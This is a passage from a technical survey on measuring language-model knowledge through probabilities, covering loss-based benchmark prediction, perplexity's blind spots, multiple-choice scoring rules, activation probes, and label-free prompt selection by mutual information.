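Developers of open models use bits more modestly, to choose between training recipes while their test models are still too weak for benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, notes that small models score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so its evaluation suite uses substitute measures for models of up to a billion parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports bits per byte on 19 benchmarks because this measure remains informative when accuracy is near chance. *Byte Language Models* computes bits per byte on ordinary text, using a validation set from Olmo 3's development with 18,523 documents from sources such as web pages, books, program code, Reddit and Wikipedia.

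In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well such choices carry over to larger models. They pretrained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of training text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which collection would produce the better billion-parameter model. Ranking the collections by the benchmark accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

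The test needed much less computing power when it used the probabilities the small models gave to the answers instead of their accuracy. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and the coding test HumanEval, more than 80% of the predictions were right with 0.01% of the computing power needed to train the large model. Other benchmarks were harder to predict. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints (saved copies) of the large models gave predictions much better than guessing.

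On five of the ten main benchmarks, the scores that worked best at small sizes were the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong. The total reflects only what Schaeffer and Koyejo call format, not whether a model prefers the right option. It may work because a collection that teaches a small model to expect this kind of text also contains what a larger model needs to learn the answers. If so, a small model's bits can forecast what a larger model will know even if the small model doesn't know it.

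Weak correlations between bits and benchmark scores are sometimes due to unstable benchmark results. *Paloma* (2023), an early suite for measuring perplexity on many kinds of text, compared six models and found no single text source whose perplexity correlated well with all tasks. But the models' rankings on the same task also changed from one checkpoint to the next, with an average correlation of only 0.51. No measure of text prediction could match rankings that change this much between checkpoints.

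### From loss to benchmark results

Researchers can now predict the loss itself accurately. Li and colleagues trained about 1,000 models and fitted a formula that gives bits per character from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For a model with 25 billion parameters, much larger than any used for the fit, the prediction was off by 0.47%.

Predicting benchmark results from the loss is much harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task results as a challenge.

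One reason is that the training data affects how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on benchmark answers. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured both for more than 6,000 checkpoints, using only the correct answer to each benchmark question. For models trained on the same data, the two losses follow a curve:

L_answers ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_answers

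Here E_text and E_answers are the lowest losses that a model trained on this data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve shifted a lot with the training data but hardly at all with the tokenizer or even the model's architecture. So two models that predict web pages equally well can differ in how well they predict answers if they were trained on different texts.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this result by assuming that models with the same training data and perplexity have the same capabilities. This assumption goes beyond the result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured the loss on correct answers. One of their models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though its loss followed the curve as closely as it did on other tests.

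Fine-tuning complicates the comparison further. Huang and colleagues tested only pretrained models, because a chat model has learned to predict structured questions and answers and is no longer a general-purpose compressor. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 fine-tuned models, all of which reason before they answer, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their benchmark results, where 1 is perfect agreement.

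An existing method that scores models by a weighted cross-entropy on worked solutions from a stronger model did no better, at 0.33, so the text was not the only problem. Patel and colleagues also used worked solutions, but they computed 80 statistics from the models' predictions at each token. One was how often the model's most probable token matched the next token in the solution, with more weight on rare tokens. The best single statistic raised the average correlation to 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81 on benchmarks that weren't used to set the weights. The models' probabilities contained information about their reasoning ability, but most of it was lost in the average cross-entropy. Extracting it required benchmark results from other tasks, so this method can't replace benchmarks altogether.

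All these studies test the model by itself. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) objects that many models now work with tools, feedback and repeated attempts, and achieve far more with them than without. Compressing a fixed text with the model alone doesn't measure this difference.

### When perplexity prefers the worse model

Sometimes a lower perplexity even goes with more mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a very simple task, where a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. The paper uses log-perplexity, the loss per token in nats.

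The theorem applies to transformers, the usual architecture of language models, if their method of encoding token positions meets a technical condition, as most common methods do. The model must decode greedily, and its probabilities must never reach zero. It must also copy some string correctly however far the string continues, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2. Under these conditions, for every sufficiently large length there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model is completely certain of the first string, its log-perplexity on these other strings approaches zero as they get longer.

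To prove this, Veličković and colleagues take a string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. By an earlier theorem, changing a small enough fraction of the input hardly changes the model's output probabilities. One bit of a long string is small enough, so the model still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The penalty for one wrong bit has a fixed maximum, so its share of the average shrinks as the string grows.

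Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the bit it expects a probability of 0.99 each time. The original string then has a log-perplexity of 0.010 nats. In the altered string, the flipped bit has a probability of 0.01, which gives it a loss of 4.6 nats, and the loss on each of the other 999 bits is unchanged. The average rises only to 0.015 nats, even though the altered string is an incorrect copy.

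The theorem proves that such strings exist, but not how common they are or how long they must be for a particular model. Veličković and colleagues therefore ran a test with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of zeros with otherwise identical strings that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of correctly copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its answer too early, but a small transformer trained only on copying showed the same pattern.

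The argument so far is mostly against averaging. Fang and colleagues make a similar case in a 2025 paper on long texts, which Veličković and colleagues quote. They say that perplexity misleads because the few tokens that matter disappear in an average over thousands. Their alternative, LongPPL, computes perplexity over far fewer tokens. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is part of the problem and that LongPPL would not necessarily suffer from it. Adding up the surprise instead of averaging it would also help. In the example, the total rises from about 10.0 to 14.6 nats, and this difference of 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) does not shrink as the string gets longer.

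However, they argue that perplexity has another fault, which appears even when each answer is a single token. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, and suppose a model gives its chosen answer the same probability c every time. If a is the share of questions it gets right, its log-perplexity is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of about 0.93 nats, nearly all of it from the wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.70 scores about 0.61 nats, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. At a confidence of 0.99, the first model would have to be right about 87% of the time to match the second model's log-perplexity.

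The first model could also lower its log-perplexity to 0.50 nats by reducing its confidence to 0.80, with its accuracy still at 80%. Its log-perplexity is higher than that because it is overconfident, which is a defect if someone wants to use the model's probabilities but doesn't affect its answers under greedy decoding. Too little confidence also raises log-perplexity. A model that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.60 has a log-perplexity of 0.55 nats. Raising its confidence to 0.85 would lower this to 0.51, even if its accuracy fell to 80%.

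How often this happens depends on the test data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd or even number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, log-perplexity and the task score correlated at −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to the score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. This was one small model on an artificial task, but the result suggests that perplexity is least reliable for data that differs from the training text.

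### One fact among 79 million bits

Compression of a large text can't detect a single fact, and a model that compresses the text better may well lack a fact that a weaker model has. Suppose a model learns the opening year of the bridge in the earlier example, and this saves 8 bits at the one place where the year occurs in Huang and colleagues' web text. At about 0.6 bits per character, the whole text takes some 79 million bits, so learning the year lowers the result by 0.00000006 bits per character. When Huang and colleagues drew new samples of web pages of the same size, the result typically varied by about 0.002, which is over 30,000 times as much.

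Loss is also a poor guide to which benchmark questions a particular model can solve. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tried to predict this for a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They scored each method by how often it ranked a solved question above an unsolved one, so guessing would score 0.5. A baseline fitted to the loss averaged 0.58 over six benchmarks and scored 0.46 on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. A small network that used the model's activations averaged 0.79.

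A correlation across models provides a reasonable first guess. If a model's bits per character suggest that it will answer 60% of a certain kind of trivia question correctly, then 60% is a fair estimate of its chance of getting any one of them right. But the estimate is the same for every question, including those the model always gets right and those it never does. Telling them apart requires scoring each question separately.

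## The same questions scored by probability and by answers

Benchmarks usually record only the answer a model gives. An evaluator can also compute the probability the model assigns to each of several possible answers. If the right answer scores highest but the model writes a different one, the evaluator can see something in the probabilities that task accuracy missed. A few studies have compared the two methods on the same models and facts, and the results depend a lot on how they turned probabilities into scores.

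### Four scoring rules

The most direct rule picks the answer with the highest total probability given the question, which is the one that takes the fewest bits. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so this rule favors short answers. Length-normalized scoring compensates by dividing the bits by the number of tokens. For example, an answer of two tokens with probability 0.1 each has a total probability of 0.01, while an answer of four tokens with probability 0.2 each has 0.0016. The direct rule picks the shorter answer, but length-normalized scoring picks the longer one because it takes fewer bits per token.

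Option-letter scoring lists all the candidate answers in the prompt, labels them A, B, C and so on, and compares the probabilities of the letters. The length and wording of the answers no longer matter, but the model has to connect each letter with its answer, and the order of the options can affect the result. Verification uses a separate prompt for each candidate, which includes the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "true" or of a letter that stands for it.

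Full-answer and length-normalized scoring measure how likely the model is to write an answer. Option-letter scoring and verification measure whether it can recognize an answer someone else wrote, which may be easier.

### Synonyms that split the probability

A model spreads its probability over all possible texts, including many that mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can distort results on multiple-choice tests. One question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets little of the remaining probability because the phrase is rare, so "puddle" can score higher. The paper calls this effect surface-form competition.

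Their correction scores each answer a by how much the question q raises its probability:

log₂ P(a | q) − log₂ P(a | d)

Here d is a short text, such as "? the answer is:", that prompts for the same kind of answer but leaves out the question, so the score is a cross-entropy reduction with d as the baseline. Suppose the question raises the probability of "puddle" from 1/1,000 to 1/250 and that of "whirlpool bath" from one in a million to 1/1,000. "Puddle" is still four times as likely, but the question reduces its cross-entropy by only 2 bits, compared with about 10 bits for "whirlpool bath", so the corrected score ranks "whirlpool bath", the right answer, first.

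Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 13 datasets. It gave the best results on most of them, but where another rule did better, the difference was large. The table shows the accuracy in percent of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on three tests, each with a different best rule.

| Test | Full answer | Length-normalized | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
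| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (grade-school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Within each row, only the scoring rule changes. Even a score that ignores the question can do well. As a check, Holtzman and colleagues also ranked answers by P(a | d) alone. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, this gives the same answer every time, and with a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model it was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 58.5% for full-answer scoring and 53.5% for the correction.

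The correction can improve accuracy even when synonyms weren't the problem. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) set an upper limit on the effect of synonyms. Synonyms can have at most the probability left over from the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the top option's lead over the runner-up, synonyms can't have changed the result. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

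They applied this test to six models on three multiple-choice datasets. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Listing the options also raised the options' total probability in models that had only been pretrained, but some of these models, such as OPT 30B, became much less accurate. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's terms, fewer bits went to format, but the decision got worse.

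The correction raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for models that benefited from seeing them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction is biased against answers that fit many questions. Such answers are already probable before the model sees any particular question, so the correction lowers their scores even when they are right.

### Bits saved on the right label

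The same subtraction, applied only to the right answer, measures how much a question helps the model predict that answer. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* to avoid the two rounds of fine-tuning that pointwise V-information normally requires. They gave one unchanged model two prompts. The first contained a few example inputs with their labels, followed by the new input. The second kept the labels but left all the inputs blank. The score is the log-probability of the right label after the first prompt minus its log-probability after the second.

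With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the scores matched accuracy almost perfectly. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the model judged 72% of the sentences correctly. It was right on all of the highest-scoring fifth and none of the lowest-scoring fifth. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was between 93% and 100% in the top fifth and between 0% and 4% in the bottom fifth.

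Most of this agreement comes from the calculation itself. The blank prompt is the same for every sentence, so for a given set of examples its term has only one value per label. Among sentences with the same label, the score therefore varies only with the probability of the right label, and the model's answer is whichever label is most probable. Since about 28% of the answers on CoLA were wrong, it isn't surprising that the lowest-scoring 20% were all wrong. The result shows that the score is consistent with the answers, but not that it contains knowledge the answers lack.

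The size of the score also measures confidence. On CoLA, the score averaged 1.2 bits for right answers and −7.7 bits for wrong ones. If a label takes one or two bits under the blank prompt, including the sentence can't reduce that by more than one or two bits, but a confident mistake can add any number of bits. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average over many questions.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether the scores depend on the examples in the prompt. Scores from different sets of examples had a median correlation of 0.71, but about 23% of the correlations were below 0.3, so a score for a single question from a single prompt can be unreliable. For most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the scores were lower on the questions that human annotators agreed about most, which is the opposite of what a measure of difficulty should show. For most of the larger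 models, the correlation with human agreement was positive.

### *Inside-Out*: three output scores and a probe

The most detailed comparison is *Inside-Out*, in which Gekhman and colleagues tested full-answer scoring, length-normalized scoring and verification. They compared all three with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations. They used about 1,700 questions about whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. These facts have a single clear answer and are hard to guess, unlike a person's profession or the capital of a country. They tested the chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

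For each question, the team collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. This produced wrong answers that the model was likely to generate, which are harder to reject than random names. For 64% of the questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the team added it. Another language model marked each candidate as right or wrong, and a manual check found that more than 99% of its marks were accurate. A program that accepted only exact matches would have missed more than half of the correct answers because of differences in wording.

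Each method then ranked the candidates, and its result for a question is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which it ranked the right answer higher. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations on a question and a candidate answer. The team trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, they used that answer as the correct example and a wrong sampled answer as the incorrect one. If the training questions had mixed known and unknown facts, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject instead of which answer was right.

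One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. This B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows Gemma 2's scores for six candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Full answer | Length-normalized | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
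| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Full-answer scoring gives "BMW" 76% of the probability and "Volvo" about 1%. Normalizing for length makes the ranking worse, because it lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". Verification does better without using any activations, although it can't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, and *Inside-Out* defines knowledge by the order alone. But the probe's highest value is 0.465, so as a true-or-false classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every candidate.

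Over the whole test, the probe ranked answers better than every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Verification was always the best output-based score, and the probe's advantage over it averaged 40%, ranging from 57% for Gemma to only 14% for Llama. So a model's output probabilities can contain more knowledge of a fact than its probability of writing the answer suggests, and its activations can contain more still.

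The gains were smaller when Gekhman and colleagues used the scores to choose a final answer from the samples. On average, greedy decoding was right for 21.2% of the questions, the sampled answer with the highest full probability for 22.3%, and the probe's choice for 23.7%. For most of the questions, choosing by full probability didn't give a right answer that greedy decoding had missed. Choosing a right answer whenever the samples included one would have raised the score to 44.3%, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

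When the team added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the probe chose correctly for 32.0% of the questions. Full-answer scoring has almost no chance of finding these answers, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples usually has a very low probability. The probe ranked a never-sampled answer first for 9% of the questions, or 7.2% counting only answers with a probability below 1%. Output probabilities can therefore miss knowledge just as generated answers do, at least under the most common scoring rule.

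### What the probe may have learned

The claim that this knowledge is hidden from the output depends on which output scores one tries. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every score based on output probabilities, but they tested only three kinds in full. None of these adjusts for how probable the answer is without the question, as Holtzman and colleagues' correction does. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labeled questions of the same four types, while the output scores had no training. The team removed overlapping facts, so the probe could not have memorized the test answers, but it could have learned what typical mistakes look like on these kinds of questions.

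Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They define an answer's basin as the set of all texts in which the model arrives at that answer, whatever the wording or the steps before it, and its basin mass as the total probability of those texts. According to their hypothesis, a probe trained to detect correct answers mostly learns to detect answers with a large basin mass. The probe seems to detect correctness because the model usually gives right answers more mass than wrong ones.

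In their most striking test, they trained probes without any correct answers. They estimated the mass of each option in multiple-choice questions from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options. They then trained a probe on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On new questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, this probe chose the right answer 78% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Scoring the text of the answers by average log-probability per token was right only 50% of the time. With three other models, the probe was right 70% to 83% of the time and the text scores 56% to 65%.

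In another experiment, the team always used the correct answer as the positive example but varied the training questions. One group of probes learned from pairs in which the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and another from pairs in which it strongly preferred the wrong one. On the same new questions, the first group beat the text scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the second did worse than the text scores in all 12. If the probes had only learned to detect correctness, reversing the model's preference in the training pairs should not have had this effect.

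Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they changed the activations of a small Gemma 3 model directly, by adding a fixed vector built to favor correct answers. The vector pushed the model toward whichever answer the model already favored, even when that answer was wrong.

They did not retest the probe from *Inside-Out*, but the objection plausibly applies to it. The model had produced all of that probe's correct training examples by greedy decoding, so in most pairs the correct answer was probably also the more likely one, and the probe could have learned either property. However, basin mass has trouble explaining why the probe ranked some right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples above wrong answers that the model did produce. If such a right answer had a total probability of 0.3% over all its wordings, the chance of it never appearing would be only about 5%, so its mass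 is probably even smaller.

The two findings could be compatible if a model recognizes some answers that it almost never writes. Yu and colleagues mostly measured probability mass with option letters, which test recognition. To test this explanation, one could list the candidate answers to one of these difficult questions with letters and check whether the letter probabilities already favor the right one. If they do, the knowledge is available in the output, but only with a different prompt.

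Yu and colleagues' results also weaken the contrast between internal knowledge and output probabilities. Their probes of the model's activations beat the probabilities of the answer texts by recovering a preference that the option letters also revealed. Activations may still be a convenient place to find this preference.

### When probability scores are too generous

A model can also do better with probability scoring than when it has to write the answer. The evaluator supplies the right answer and, in most methods, a short list of wrong ones, so the model may only need to rank the right answer above implausible ones. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) converted four tests with written answers into probability tests and followed eight pretrained models through their training. In one version, the wrong answers were taken from other questions at random. For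 a question about which European country first abolished capital punishment, the alternatives to "Norway" were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". Norway is the only country among these options, so a model can choose it without having learned which country abolished capital punishment first.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the models' multiple-choice scores rose quickly at the start of training and then leveled off, while their ability to write correct solutions improved much later. Early on, the probability scores suggested an ability that the models could not yet use to write solutions. Hangya and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models did worse on open-ended versions of multiple-choice questions.

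Multiple-choice scores were still useful for following a model's progress. During training, their correlation with scores on written answers averaged 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.86 on a set of programming tasks. The correlation was equally strong when the wrong options were chosen at random, so even an easy test can show the right trend. Hangya and colleagues consider these tests a low-compute supplement to written answers, not a replacement.

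Scoring only the right answer, without alternatives, was much less reliable. The right answer's log-probability had a correlation of −0.58 with written accuracy on TriviaQA and −0.19 on the programming tasks. On TriviaQA, the listed answer became less probable as models got better at answering. The team has no explanation for this, but the models may increasingly word the answer differently, as with "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath". Whatever the cause, a rise in the cross-entropy of a reference answer doesn't prove that a model has lost the fact.

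The choice of method can also affect comparisons between models. In *daVinci-LLM*, a report on training an open 3-billion-parameter model, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested other pretrained models on MMLU exam questions in two ways. OLMo-2-7B was 0.20 percentage points ahead of the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B when they compared the probabilities of the options, but Qwen was 2.90 points ahead when the models had to write out an answer. The first gap is practically a tie, so only the written answers showed a clear difference.

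Qin and colleagues think that Qwen's training text contained more questions with answers, which taught it to put what it knows into an answer. This is a guess, because Qwen's developers have not published what that text contained. The written test also let the models reason step by step, while the probability test did not, so better reasoning could explain some or all of Qwen's gain. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of practice at answering questions. Gupta, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Refinement*, suspect a similar gap in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, but they used different tasks for the two kinds of scoring.

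Probability scores can also correct an underestimate of a model's knowledge. Huang, Lin and Lin (2026), in *TCMQA*, tested 29 chat models on 38,279 five-option questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine. Their program lets a model write up to 16 tokens and searches the text for option letters. From the same run, it also takes the log-probabilities of the five letters at the first token and picks the most probable letter. A model that begins with an explanation can fail the text test but still pass the probability test if the correct letter is the most probable of the five.

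A difference between the two results then points to a problem with format, but Huang and colleagues report only one accuracy figure per model, not the size of this difference. The letter method can't fully answer the roughly 6% of questions that have several correct options, because it selects only the most probable letter. When a model begins its answer with an ordinary word, the letters also share only a small part of the probability at that position, and their ranking there may differ from their ranking at the point where the model would name its choice.

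The top letter's lead over the next one is a rough measure of confidence. In every model family, answers with a larger lead were more often right, but the scale of the lead varied by a factor of almost ten between families. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3.5-9B had similar accuracy (78% and 75%), but the average lead was 9.5 nats larger for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen2.5-14B and only 3.1 nats larger in Qwen3.5-9B. An evaluator therefore can't use the same threshold for every model, even on the same questions.

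### Chat training, reasoning and closed models

Researchers developed most of these scoring rules for pretrained models, which are not trained to answer questions briefly. Chat training makes models more likely to use the requested format, so a smaller share of the bits comes from the format and a larger share from the choice of answer. This is why surface-form competition nearly disappears when instruction-tuned models see the options, and why Holtzman and colleagues' correction often becomes harmful. Chat training also makes verification practical, because the model has learned to follow instructions to judge an answer.

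Scoring a chat model requires its exact conversation format. Gekhman and colleagues placed each answer between the same markers that would surround it if the model had written it. Without these markers, the score would measure the answer's probability in an unusual document instead of in a reply to a user. The difference between pretrained and chat models is getting smaller. In the last stage of daVinci-LLM's pretraining, 70% of the text was questions with answers.

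Reasoning before the answer changes what the evaluator needs to measure. A model can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning r, so the probability of an answer a is a sum over all of them:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) P(a | q, r)

When an answer has only one wording, this is Yu and colleagues' basin mass. Nobody can compute the full sum, and scoring the answer directly after the question only measures how well the model does without reasoning. The evaluator can instead sample chains of reasoning, compute the probability of the right answer after each one, and average these probabilities.

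Averaging the probabilities and then converting to bits gives a different score from averaging the bit scores. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 after two chains and 0.1 after two others. The average probability is 0.5, which is 1 bit. Averaging the four bit scores gives about 1.7 bits, because the logarithm gives more weight to the failures. If each chain ends by stating its conclusion, the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, and the method hardly differs from counting how many samples are right.

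An approach that takes less compute is to score a reference solution together with its reasoning. When Hangya and colleagues did this on GSM8K, log-probability correlated with written accuracy at 0.81, compared with 0.13 when they scored the final number alone. Most of the solution's tokens are reasoning, and at the final number the model often only has to finish the last calculation. The score therefore mainly measures how predictable one particular solution method is, so a model that would solve the problem differently may score poorly.

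The biggest obstacle in late 2026 is access to the strongest models' probabilities. Between 2021 and 2023, Holtzman, Wiegreffe, Lu and their colleagues could all score GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters. The 2025 and 2026 studies in this section scored only models with publicly available weights, none with more than 15 billion parameters. Computing costs are part of the reason, but the strongest models now run only on their developers' servers, and the developers decide which probabilities outsiders can see. Some services return only text.

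Others return a short list of the most probable next tokens, which is often enough to compare option letters but may not be enough to calculate a cross-entropy. In the test of Chinese medicine, Huang and colleagues give any letter missing from the list a log-probability of minus infinity. That works for choosing the top letter, but it would make the cross-entropy of a missing letter infinite. If the last token on the list has a probability of 0.001, any missing token has at most that probability, so its cross-entropy is at least about 10 bits.

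When a service returns only text, evaluators have to estimate probabilities by counting samples. With four hundred samples, they can estimate a probability near 0.5 to within about 5 percentage points, so verification and option letters remain usable. Full-answer scoring loses much more of its value, because its main advantage is that it can measure answers too rare to appear in a sample. Probes can't be used on such a model because they require its activations.

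## Experiments on choosing and altering prompts

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can give very different results. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that OPT 175B, a model Meta released in 2022, sorted news articles by topic with 40.9% accuracy when prompted with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Finding the better prompt normally requires a set of questions with known answers, but several methods try to find it from the model's probabilities alone.

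Even when such a method works, it is unclear what the better prompt shows about the model. The two questions about the news are templates, with the same wording for every article, so neither can reveal the topic of a particular one. Choosing the best of 100 templates by their accuracy adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the answers to the entire test, and choosing without labels adds none. Most of the extra 30 points must therefore come from the articles and from what the model learned in training. But the better wording may only have made the task clearer or removed a bias toward one of the labels.

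### Mutual information without correct answers

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose the template with the highest mutual information between the inputs X and the model's answers Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Without using the correct answers at any step, they put each input into the template, read off the probability of each possible answer, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. H(Y | X) is the average entropy of these distributions, which is low when the model is confident about each input. H(Y) is the entropy of the average distribution, which is high when the model uses all the answers about equally often.

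Suppose there are four film reviews, two positive and two negative. The table shows the probability of "positive" under four templates, with the entropies in bits.

| Template | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | H(Y) | H(Y given X) | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 100% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 50% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 100% |
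| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0% |

Template B scores zero because the model gives the same answer for every review. With Template C, the model classifies every review correctly, but the template scores close to zero because the model is very unsure of its answers. Template D scores as high as A even though every answer is wrong. This could happen if D's question is whether the review is a complaint and the researcher's program counts "yes" as "positive".

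Swapping the labels doesn't change the score, because mutual information measures how strongly the answers depend on the inputs, regardless of what the answers are called. Under template D, the model still separates the positive reviews from the negative ones, and a few labeled reviews would reveal the swap. But a template that made the model sort the reviews by length, with equal confidence, could also score 0.53 bits, even if its answers had nothing to do with sentiment.

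Sorensen and colleagues expect the score to work because large models trained for about one pass through their data tend to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. They also argue that processing an input can't add information, so the template with the highest score preserves the most information. This second argument is unconvincing because Y in the calculation is the model's own answer, which changes with the template, rather than the correct label. The link between score and accuracy therefore depends on calibration and has to be tested.

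They tested the method on eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and on eight datasets, including reading comprehension, common-sense questions and film reviews. Each dataset had 20 handwritten templates and a sample of 500 inputs. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen template beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three of them. On average, the method closed 90% of the gap between the average and the best template. For example, if the average accuracy were 60% and the best 80%, the chosen template would have an accuracy of 78%.

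The score correlated strongly with accuracy on most datasets for the largest models. On ROCStories, where the model fills in a missing word in a short story, the correlation was 0.68, or 0.72 when the answer had to match the missing word exactly. With smaller models, the correlation was much less reliable on half of the datasets. One of these was WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the best template reached only 54% there, against 50% for guessing, so no method of selecting templates could do much better than guessing.

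Even with only a few examples, the method chose better templates on average than choosing by the number of correct answers on those same examples. But a high score doesn't show why a template works, and the reason varies with the task. In SQuAD, a reading test, each passage contains the answer, so a good template helps the model find and copy it. Common-sense questions require the model to draw much more on its training.

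Other label-free methods have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to predict, so the method adds logical consistency rules, such as that A and B can't each be better than the other. Swapping all the labels would still satisfy that rule, although the swapped labels might be harder for the model to predict. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) warn that training on signals from a model's own outputs can reinforce its errors.

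### One comparison of many selection rules

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared mutual information with other rules for choosing prompts in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, using 13 datasets with 100 prompts for each. They tested ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters but report mainly on OPT 2.7B because the others showed nearly the same pattern.

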